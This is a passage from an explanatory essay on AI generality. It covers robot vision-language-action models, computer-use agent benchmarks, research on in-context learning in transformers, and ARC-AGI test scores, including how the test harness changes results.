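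*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tests the same idea with more varied bodies. The model is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. DeepMind used one set of weights to control ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot; a pair of Franka industrial arms; and Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. Each robot could do some tasks that only another robot's training data had covered, while models trained on a single body did poorly on these tasks. The humanoid had the least data of its own and gained the most from the other robots' data. ALOHA had the most data of its own and gained little until DeepMind added a training method designed to align the different bodies.

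DeepMind had earlier fine-tuned separate specialist models for the Franka arms and the humanoid. These models could do little beyond variations of the tasks they were trained on, which counts against the idea that a robot works best with its own specialized model.

### What robots can do in 2026

DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It extended control from a humanoid robot's upper body to its whole body, so the robot Apollo can walk to a shelf, crouch and put something away. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives DeepMind's own success rates, some of which appear below.

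| Task | Hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Inserting parts precisely | Two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Sorting varied tools into kits | Two-fingered gripper | 78.9% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |
| Closing a rubbish bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
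| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |

The results for the five-fingered hand are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with the robot having 25 attempts at each task. With so few attempts, a measured rate of 36% is compatible with a true rate between about 20% and 55%. Still, most adults would succeed nearly every time.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the next version, released on 10 November, DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apollo robots on active production lines in Hungary and Germany took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them on trays in the order each car needed, with a 96% success rate. In the laboratory, DeepMind tried more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before. Even the largest of these gains would raise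 success on the dustpan task only from 32% to 64%.

The factory result followed a few weeks of extra training, so it partly reflects specialisation. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, stressed that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. Her statement supports the trade-off claim for present-day robots, even though she has a commercial interest in general-purpose ones.

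### Tests that other researchers have run

Outside researchers mostly test models whose weights they can download, such as π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. π0.5 is meant to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it has never been in. Most outside tests take place in simulation, and the results depend heavily on the simulation used.

*Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) compares these two models and Nvidia's GR00T-N1 on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. Each model was first fine-tuned with 50 demonstrations per task.

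| Model | LIBERO | RoboCasa, all tasks | RoboCasa, picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| π0 | 94.4% | 42.4% | 14.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 41.4% | 21.5% |

The scores in the first column overstate how well robots handle household objects. In November 2026 another model completed 1,967 of 2,000 LIBERO episodes, according to *NF-VLA* (2026), so LIBERO can no longer separate good models from better ones. Kitchen tasks remain harder. *VP-VLA* (2026) reports a best average of 53.8% on 24 humanoid tabletop tasks from the same RoboCasa family, with 50 trials per task.

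These models had all been trained on the tasks they were tested on. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) also tests π0.5 on tasks absent from its training, such as closing a microwave or putting an umbrella in a stand. The model succeeded 24% of the time on average over five runs. Its results varied widely even on familiar tasks. It took the meat off a grill every time but never put a ring on a square peg.

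Tests on real robots use much smaller samples. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) gives a model ten attempts at each task. On long tasks with unfamiliar objects, the model scored 82.5% with an extra stage of pretraining, while a baseline without it scored 47.5%. On short, familiar tasks, the scores were 92.5% and 77.5%. Broad training therefore seems to help most when the situation is new, although the developers ran these tests themselves and the scores for long tasks include partial credit.

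*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes an independent benchmark in which seven models made more than 800 attempts at tasks on real robots. One of them, ACT, is a small network that learns by imitating demonstrations and has no web pretraining. It succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts at familiar tasks and 3 of 40 at altered ones. Since a narrow system can also fail at familiar tasks, we can't assume that a robot makes mistakes because its model covers too many tasks.

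### Agents that use computers

The same language models that chat and write code can also operate a computer, by taking in screenshots and responding with clicks and keystrokes. This is easier than working in a kitchen, because nothing slips or breaks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a much harder set of 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must read the company's rules, pick the right amount out of messy receipts, check bank records, notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 again did best, but it completed only 20.6% of the tasks, at a cost of about $72 each.

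The benchmark also gives credit for completing parts of a task, and by that measure Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%, which means it earned about 43% of the credit on average on the tasks it did not finish. The agents failed because they forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work, and only rarely because they could not work the controls. No model in that comparison completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

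GPT-5.5 earned more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks needing visual precision (51.2% to 43.9%), but less on tasks where the agent had to know when to consult the user (43.1% to 52.0%). Neither model is simply better than the other, which fits the many-dimensions claim.

Fable 5.2's score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, five months later, suggests rapid progress, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the benchmark version changed. The right comparison also depends on how Anthropic scored the model. If it gave partial credit, the score should be compared with the earlier 54.8%, and if it counted only fully completed tasks, with the 20.6%. Tools can also change results. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that can type commands directly into the computer as well as use the screen, which makes some tasks much easier.

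### Why robots lag behind

LeCun thinks the lag shows that the whole approach is wrong. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that language models have succeeded "because language is easy". He argued that they can pass the bar exam and write code but do not deal with the real world, and that this is why there are no domestic robots. In his view, the models cannot predict the consequences of actions well enough to plan. The lag has several other possible explanations, with different implications for the sceptics.

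One explanation for the lag is a lack of data. People have been filling the internet with text for decades, but they haven't recorded the forces in their fingers. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that DeepMind's touch training used a dataset with 5,000 hours of handling objects, which is less than a year of a person's waking life. The results from Gemini Robotics 1.5 support this explanation, because the robot with the least data gained the most from other robots' data. If data is the main obstacle, the lag should shrink as companies collect more or make better simulations, and it would be little evidence either way on whether general intelligence is possible.

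Speed is another constraint, because a robot that is dropping a glass can't take a minute to respond as a chatbot can. DeepMind kept Gato small so that it could control a robot arm in real time. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on distant servers, which adds a delay, and ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) reports that DeepMind said the previous version's movements still needed to be faster. However, *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a model that runs 32 times a second on one consumer graphics card and still succeeds in 97.6% of LIBERO episodes.

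Hardware and touch matter too. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* describes a gap between reliable grippers and fragile five-fingered hands. But the same hand unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time and screwed one in only 36% of the time. It can clearly hold and turn a bulb, but screwing one in also requires lining up the thread, which people do largely by feel. The problem therefore probably lies in sensing and control as well as in the mechanism. Developers can check this by having a person operate the robot remotely. If the person succeeds, the hardware is good enough.

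The low RoboCasa scores can't be due to broken hardware or slow computers, because RoboCasa is a simulation. A simulated robot has no worn motors, and a simulator normally waits for the model's next command. The scores are more consistent with a lack of suitable training, or with LeCun's view that the models do not understand physical events well enough. These explanations are hard to tell apart, because a model with little experience of objects would also be bad at predicting what they will do.

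The oldest explanation is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao, quoted in Inc. Russia, similarly says that what is intuitive for people is hard for robots. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so much that people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people find it hard even when it is simple.

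The observation has held up fairly well, but it is not a law. Some tasks, such as proving deep theorems, are hard for both computers and people, but they attract no attention because they aren't paradoxical. We also can't infer from the paradox how much training a machine would need to make up for the head start evolution gave people.

### What the lag means for the sceptics

If Moravec was right, people handle objects well because they have special equipment for seeing and moving, which supports the premise of the sceptics' human-specialisation claim. But his explanation also weakens another of their claims, because a machine could be bad at folding laundry for lack of that equipment and still have whatever ability people use to learn law or chemistry.

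The way robots have improved also counts against the idea that each machine needs its own kind of mind. Web pretraining helped RT-2, and one robot has learned from another's experience, neither of which would have happened if physical skills had nothing in common with one another or with language. The low success rates show that a great deal is missing, but not that separate systems would do better, and some of the separate systems did worse.

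Many definitions, including those of Morris's and Chen's teams, avoid the problem by leaving out physical tasks. Hassabis similarly defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. This exclusion is reasonable, because a person who becomes paralysed does not become less intelligent. It also does not automatically favour the models, since Hassabis said in January 2026 that they were "nowhere near" AGI even by his definition.

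Counting only cognitive tasks does beg the question if "cognitive" comes to mean whatever can be done at a keyboard. A paralysed person can still look around a kitchen and tell someone else exactly what to pick up and where to put it. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) tests this kind of ability with simulated household chores, which the models can do without hands. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, recognised the main goal 92% of the time, but it was right only 29% of the time when it had to identify the action, the object and the object's place in the image. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63% on the same test, so the weakness varies between models, and newer ones may have less of it.

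Perceiving where things are and predicting what will happen to them are cognitive abilities by any ordinary standard, so a fair definition of general intelligence should include them, though it can ignore the strength of a robot's grip. Tests of these abilities should use problems that a person could solve by looking and giving instructions. A model that fails such a test lacks part of human intelligence. If it passes but handles objects badly, that is a different problem, and it counts against Kelly's critics only if they claim that one machine can already do everything people do.

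## Can a language model learn a new task from its prompt?

People often give a finished model a new task by describing it or showing a few examples, and the model often succeeds. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so anything it learns about the task must come from the prompt. If much of a model's breadth comes from separate training on many kinds of problem, then without in-context learning it might fail at kinds its developers had not trained it on. It would then have a wide range of skills but little of what Chollet calls intelligence.

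Suppose the prompt is "chat = cat, chien = dog, pain =". The model only predicts what text comes next, as it did in pretraining. After two French words with their English translations, the most likely continuation is "bread". If the prompt were just "pain =", the model might continue with "suffering".

### What GPT-3 did with a few examples

Before 2020, developers usually pretrained a network and then fine-tuned a copy for each task on thousands of labelled examples. This produced a separate specialist for each task, much as Kelly expected. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 without fine-tuning. They gave it an instruction alone, one example, or as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100.

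In one test, GPT-3 had to recover words with stray symbols between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It got 8% right with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Smaller versions of the model gained much less from the examples. GPT-3 could also use invented words. When the prompt defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence about playing one at home. When the prompt defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, it made up a past tense, "screeghed".

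This seemed to answer the sceptics because a single trained model could do unfamiliar tasks after seeing a handful of examples. Chollet had argued a year earlier that a network has skill but no intelligence once its training ends, but this model still seemed to be acquiring skills.

GPT-3 also failed clearly at some tasks. It almost never reversed the letters of a word correctly, even after a hundred examples. This may be partly because it receives text as tokens, which often cover most of a word, rather than as separate letters. It also did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

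### Choosing a known skill or learning a new rule

In-context learning could mean that the model uses the examples in its prompt to select a skill it already has, or that it infers a new rule from them. Only the second possibility adds much to the case for generality. Brown and colleagues could not tell which was happening. They thought that GPT-3 probably learned to handle scrambled and invented words from the prompt, but that it must have learned to translate during pretraining.

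Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed the first account. To predict a document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and it can infer the task behind a list of examples in the same way. If $c$ stands for a possible task, the model's prediction is

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

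The model predicts what would come next under each task it knows, and gives more weight to tasks that fit the prompt. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the list contains translations and a 90% probability that it contains synonyms. If each pair is 50 times as likely in a list of translations as in a list of synonyms, the probability of translations rises to 85% after one pair and 99.6% after two. The model then answers "bread", but it has not learned any French from the prompt.

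Some evidence fits this account well. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) describes earlier research in which random answers in the examples made little difference to performance on certain text tasks. A model learning a rule from those examples should have failed. But the paper also cites experiments in unfamiliar domains where models did seem to use the answers.

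The symbol test also leaves this question open. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, so its 8% score may mean that it could already clean up the words but failed to interpret the instruction to do so. To tell whether GPT-3 learned the task from the prompt or could already do it, researchers need to know exactly what was in the training data, which is almost impossible with text from the internet.

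### Learning functions that were not in the training data

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) solved this problem by training small transformers from scratch on numbers alone. Each prompt gave example inputs and outputs of a function that multiplies each input number by a hidden weight and adds up the results. With two inputs, the examples might be (1, 0) → 3 and (1, 1) → 5. The weights must then be 3 and 2, so the answer for (2, 3) is 12. The functions in the study had 20 inputs, and the researchers drew new random weights for each prompt.

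On functions that had not appeared in training, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares, the best possible method here, needs 20 examples to find the weights exactly.

Memory of the training functions cannot explain this. The network was trained on 32 million functions, but if it had picked the closest one, its error would have been about 0.2. It did almost as well after training on only 10,000 functions, when picking the closest one would have given an error of about 0.5. It also wasn't copying answers from similar examples in the prompt, because it still did well when the question came from a different region of the input space than all the examples.

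Garg and colleagues got similar results with harder families of functions. On random decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, a transformer had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples. A standard program for learning such trees had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when the researchers simplified its inputs.

So a transformer can learn a rule that wasn't in its training data. However, Garg's team had trained each network for this purpose, on millions of prompts from one family of functions, and the "new" functions differed from the old ones only in their details. The method each network learned was also less general than least squares. When the inputs were three times as large as in training, the error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, while least squares would still have been exact.

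### How much variety the training needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked when a network learns a general method and when it only recognises old tasks. They used functions of the same type with eight inputs, added noise, and varied the number of different functions in training. They then compared the network with two ideal methods. The recall method considers only the functions from training and averages them, counting a function more if it fits the prompt better. This is the purest form of Xie's account. The general method, ridge regression, allows the function to have any weights.

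With up to 64 training functions, the network behaved like the recall method and did badly on new functions. As the number grew, it moved towards the general method, with the decisive change between about 16,000 and 33,000 functions. More training on the same functions pushed the network towards recall below that range and towards the general method above it.

The second result is surprising because recall was still the better strategy on the training data, so a network that minimised its training error perfectly would never have learned the general method. Covering the possible functions by brute force can't explain the result, because when Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of inputs, the space of possible functions grew exponentially but the threshold only about doubled.

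The experiment shows that both accounts of in-context learning can be true of the same kind of network, depending on its training. It also suggests why a broad mixture of training data might produce an ability to learn as well as a collection of skills. But nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of internet text, so we can't say whether a language model is above such a threshold. It may be above the threshold for some families of task and below it for others. *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) summarises research on language models that is consistent with the experiment. It reports that more varied pretraining helps with unfamiliar tasks, but that models fail when a task matches no type they can retrieve.

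A new task can also be a combination of old ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyses mathematically how a model can do a long task that was absent from pretraining if a plan breaks it into parts that were present. This falls between recognising a task and learning one from scratch, and it probably covers much of what people mean when they say they gave a model a new task. People also learn most new tasks by combining things they already know.

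### A circuit for continuing patterns

Researchers have found part of the mechanism for learning from a prompt. Transformers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, so B is marked with A. The induction head finds the token marked with A and copies it.

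In the opening of a *Harry Potter* book, for example, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" several times. Once a model had induction heads, it got better at predicting "Dursley", but worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appeared.

The induction heads formed abruptly, early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. One-layer networks, which normally cannot form these heads, hardly improved. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough, those networks improved too. Removing the heads from small models built only from attention layers eliminated almost all in-context learning, but for large models the researchers had only correlational evidence.

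*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to somewhat larger models, using artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but still beat chance, so it must have had some other mechanism. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

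Induction heads are general in one sense, because they work for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training. But they are also very simple. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that changes along three dimensions of the weights accounted for their appearance in a minimal transformer. Olsson's team suspect that large models have a looser version, which finds something *similar* to A and predicts something similar to B. This would be close to Chollet's table of past situations, except that the model fills it in while reading the prompt. Garg's networks must have been doing something more sophisticated, since methods based on similar examples did far worse on the same functions.

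### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

The best-known test with a real subject uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's 500-page grammar of Kalamang in their prompts and asked them to translate. Their translations improved a great deal, and many people took this to show that a model could learn a language by reading about its grammar.

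In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) checked which part of the book had helped. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated sentences and word pairs separately from its explanations. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation's words and letters match those of a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
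|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for most or all of the improvement. In translation into Kalamang, the whole book scores 3.6 points higher than the examples alone. However, Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt, and the gap nearly vanished when they laid out the examples more clearly and added word-by-word glosses. A simple word list also led to higher scores than the grammar explanations. The test had only 100 sentences, so it could have missed a small benefit from the grammar.

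A person would probably use the book differently. In one of its sentences, the Kalamang words for "dog", "fish" and "ate" come in that order. A reader who learns that the verb follows its object can apply this rule to every other sentence. Aycock's team found no evidence that Gemini used the book's explanations this way when translating. The team also tried replacing the explanations with a standardised list of the language's grammatical features, such as its rules of word order. This list helped a little with a different task, telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

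Gemini must have taken the Kalamang vocabulary from the prompt, so it did more than recognise a familiar task. But it could already translate, and it mostly picked up words and patterns from examples. Its Kalamang scores were also low. It scored 65.2 from Nepali to English with no help, though on different sentences. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and newer models that reason in steps may make better use of written rules.

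A small specialist model translated about as well as the general model. Aycock's team fine-tuned it on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang and 28.6 into English. In-context learning therefore gave the general model no clear advantage in skill, though it did avoid the need for extra training.

### What is left when the session ends

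The limit on a prompt's length rose from 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 to a million for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a whole grammar book now fits. But a shorter prompt can work better. When a program picked out a few relevant example sentences for each word, Gemini scored 38.9 on translation into Kalamang, higher than with the whole book, and the prompt was less than a hundredth as long. The useful sentences may be harder to find among 100,000 words.

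The more serious limit is that the model loses what it learned from the prompt when the session ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares in-context learning to long-term memory loss, because the model's parameters do not change. After translating Kalamang all day, Gemini would be no better at translating it in a new session than it was before. A user can save notes and paste them into the next prompt, but the model has to read them again every time, and they take up space that it needs for other work.

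Developers can make learning last by fine-tuning the model, but this does not reliably work as well as putting examples in the prompt. When Aycock's team fine-tuned Gemini on the Kalamang examples, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than when the same examples were in its prompt. With Llama 3.1, a smaller model from Meta, fine-tuning worked better than prompting for translation into Kalamang. Fine-tuning can also damage other skills, as it did in the experiments on negative transfer.

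This limit does not show that language models lack general intelligence. Some people with severe amnesia can hold a conversation and solve an unfamiliar puzzle but remember none of it the next day, and we still consider them intelligent. By Chollet's own standard of skill-acquisition efficiency, learning a rule from 20 examples counts toward intelligence even if the learner soon forgets it. Tests such as his ARC puzzles try to measure how well current models learn harder rules from a few examples.

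But forgetting limits what a general learner can achieve, because people build new skills on old ones. Someone who spent a year learning Kalamang would find a related language easier, but a model that had learned Kalamang only from its prompt would start the related language with the same weights it had before.

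## How well do models solve problems designed to be new to them?

Each puzzle in Chollet's ARC tests has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples or by experiment. He meant the tests to measure how well a system learns rather than how much it has stored. Language models have gone from very low to very high scores on all three versions so far. It is less clear how much this shows about efficiency, which was central to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

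### One puzzle, step by step

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of grids. Each grid has up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

In a simple made-up example, the first grids contain blue shapes, and in the second grids each shape has turned red or green.

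1. In the first pair, a large ring turns red and a small solid block turns green. Either large shapes turn red, or hollow ones do.
2. In the second pair, a small ring turns red and a large block turns green, so size doesn't matter.
3. In the third pair, a shape like the letter U turns green, so a shape must enclose its gap completely to turn red.
4. The new grid contains a ring, a U and a solid cross. The solver colours the ring red and the other two green.

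Solving these puzzles requires only basic ideas such as "object" and "inside". Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next. Language models usually receive the coloured grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

### How the three versions differ

ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and now runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format, but their rules have several steps or use symbols whose meaning the solver must work out. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

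ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games have no instructions or stated goal. A player might press a key, see a small square move, steer it into various shapes to learn what they do, and find that touching one ends the level. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

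Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are private. The foundation deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different rules. It uses half of the private games to test companies' models and keeps the other half for a competition.

### What counts as human performance

Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public, but the average test-taker scored 60%.

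The foundation also says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels, not that a typical person could complete every game.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the number of actions as well as on success. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the AI took, the score for that level is roughly

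$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. An AI that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as people do therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as people, would score 6.7%.

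The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline was at first the second-best of the ten players. Against that baseline, the best model at launch scored 0.37%. In April the foundation changed the baseline to roughly the median player among those who completed the level, which raised the best launch score to 0.50%. Both scores are so low that the models must have failed to complete even the first level of most games, or completed it very inefficiently.

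### How the scores rose

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. Language models broke through in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of 100 private puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the cost as $2,680, or about $27 per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder at first, and o3 scored only 3.0% on it in May 2025. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in that year's competition, by a team from Nvidia, reached 24.0% at $0.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq then claimed 75% for GPT-5.2 running inside Poetiq's software. The Decoder notes that this was above the human average, but ARC Prize had not yet confirmed the result on its private puzzles. By July 2026 the best score was above 90%.

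Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. The foundation ran all the tests in this table on its private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What the model keeps between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Its last reply | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Notes it chooses to keep | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Notes it chooses to keep | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
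| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its hidden reasoning and a compressed history | 99.9% |

On 18 November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model had scored 100% and that the foundation had confirmed the score. TecStudio does not say which arrangement the model used or what the run cost. If the model used the same arrangement that produced the 99.9% score, the improvement is negligible.

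### Reasoning, search and practice

The foundation credits most of the progress on the first two versions to reasoning. Models that answer immediately from pretraining alone still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, even though developers had been making them larger for years. Models like o3 first write out a long chain of reasoning, so they can propose a rule, find that it fails on the second example, and try another. This takes a lot of computing, and OpenAI also had o3 tested with 1,024 attempts per puzzle instead of six, which used 172 times as much computing.

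Searching for programs is an older method. The winner in 2020 hand-coded a set of simple grid operations, and a computer tried combinations of them until one fitted the examples. Language models can now write the programs. In mid-2026, ARC Prize gave first place in an ARC-AGI-3 competition to a small language model that plays the games by writing and running Python code.

Developers can also train a system on similar puzzles. The best entries in the 2024 and 2025 competitions kept training during the test, using the examples in the puzzles they had to solve, and Nvidia's team also trained its system on artificial puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network with no pretraining, which he trained only on ARC puzzles for an hour and a half on one graphics card. By his own measurement, it solved 44% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The network can't read a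 sentence, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 does not require general intelligence. The same network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation suspects that the large models have had heavy practice too. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The private puzzles are then new only in the sense that the model has not seen those exact ones. As evidence, the foundation cites a puzzle on which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This matches ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini must therefore have learned about ARC from its training data, but it could have done so from the thousands of web pages that discuss the public puzzles, without Google generating puzzles on a large scale.

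### Why one model has two scores

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, controls what the model sees at each step and what it retains from earlier steps. In the foundation's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra starts each move with only the notes it has saved. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's own system preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at several settings for how much the model reasons.

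| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The last row is the most surprising because the second harness raised the model's score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, when there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit probably came from remembering what had happened in the game. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra without reasoning in the second harness beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the first by 34 points.

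TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, including its own. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the harness mattered. Sol's score on the public games tripled to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compress its history. The public games are easier, so this score isn't comparable with those in the first table.

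Whether such help is fair depends on where it comes from. In early tests, a harness designed at Duke University around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its designers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out such harnesses but accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for the test, as long as the company reports them and their cost.

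This distinction seems right. The people who set the human baseline could remember what they had just tried and why, so a model that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to theirs. The 99.9% score is therefore the better estimate of what Astra can do as people use it, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing companies. The lower score also shows that Astra was much worse at deciding what to write down than one might expect of such a capable model. The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

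### Do the scores show learning or stored knowledge?

ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against at least the simple form of some critics' claim that language models only retrieve and recombine what they have stored. OpenAI could not have trained Astra on the private games unless the games leaked. A table of past situations, like the one Chollet described in 2019, would contain nothing close enough to copy. Random play does not work either, because the foundation rejected any level that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

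Astra's notes also look like those of a system learning how a game works. It invented a shorthand for each game to record positions, rules and planned moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one for combat and one to predict the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

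A more careful critic can say that Astra has stored general methods for playing small grid games. OpenAI could have generated thousands of similar games for training in the roughly five months between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's test. No published evidence shows that it did, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Even after such practice, Astra would have had to discover the rules of each private game for itself, but its result would be weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar problem of another kind. People who take the test have also had practice, from years of handling objects and often from playing video games.

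### Was the learning efficient?

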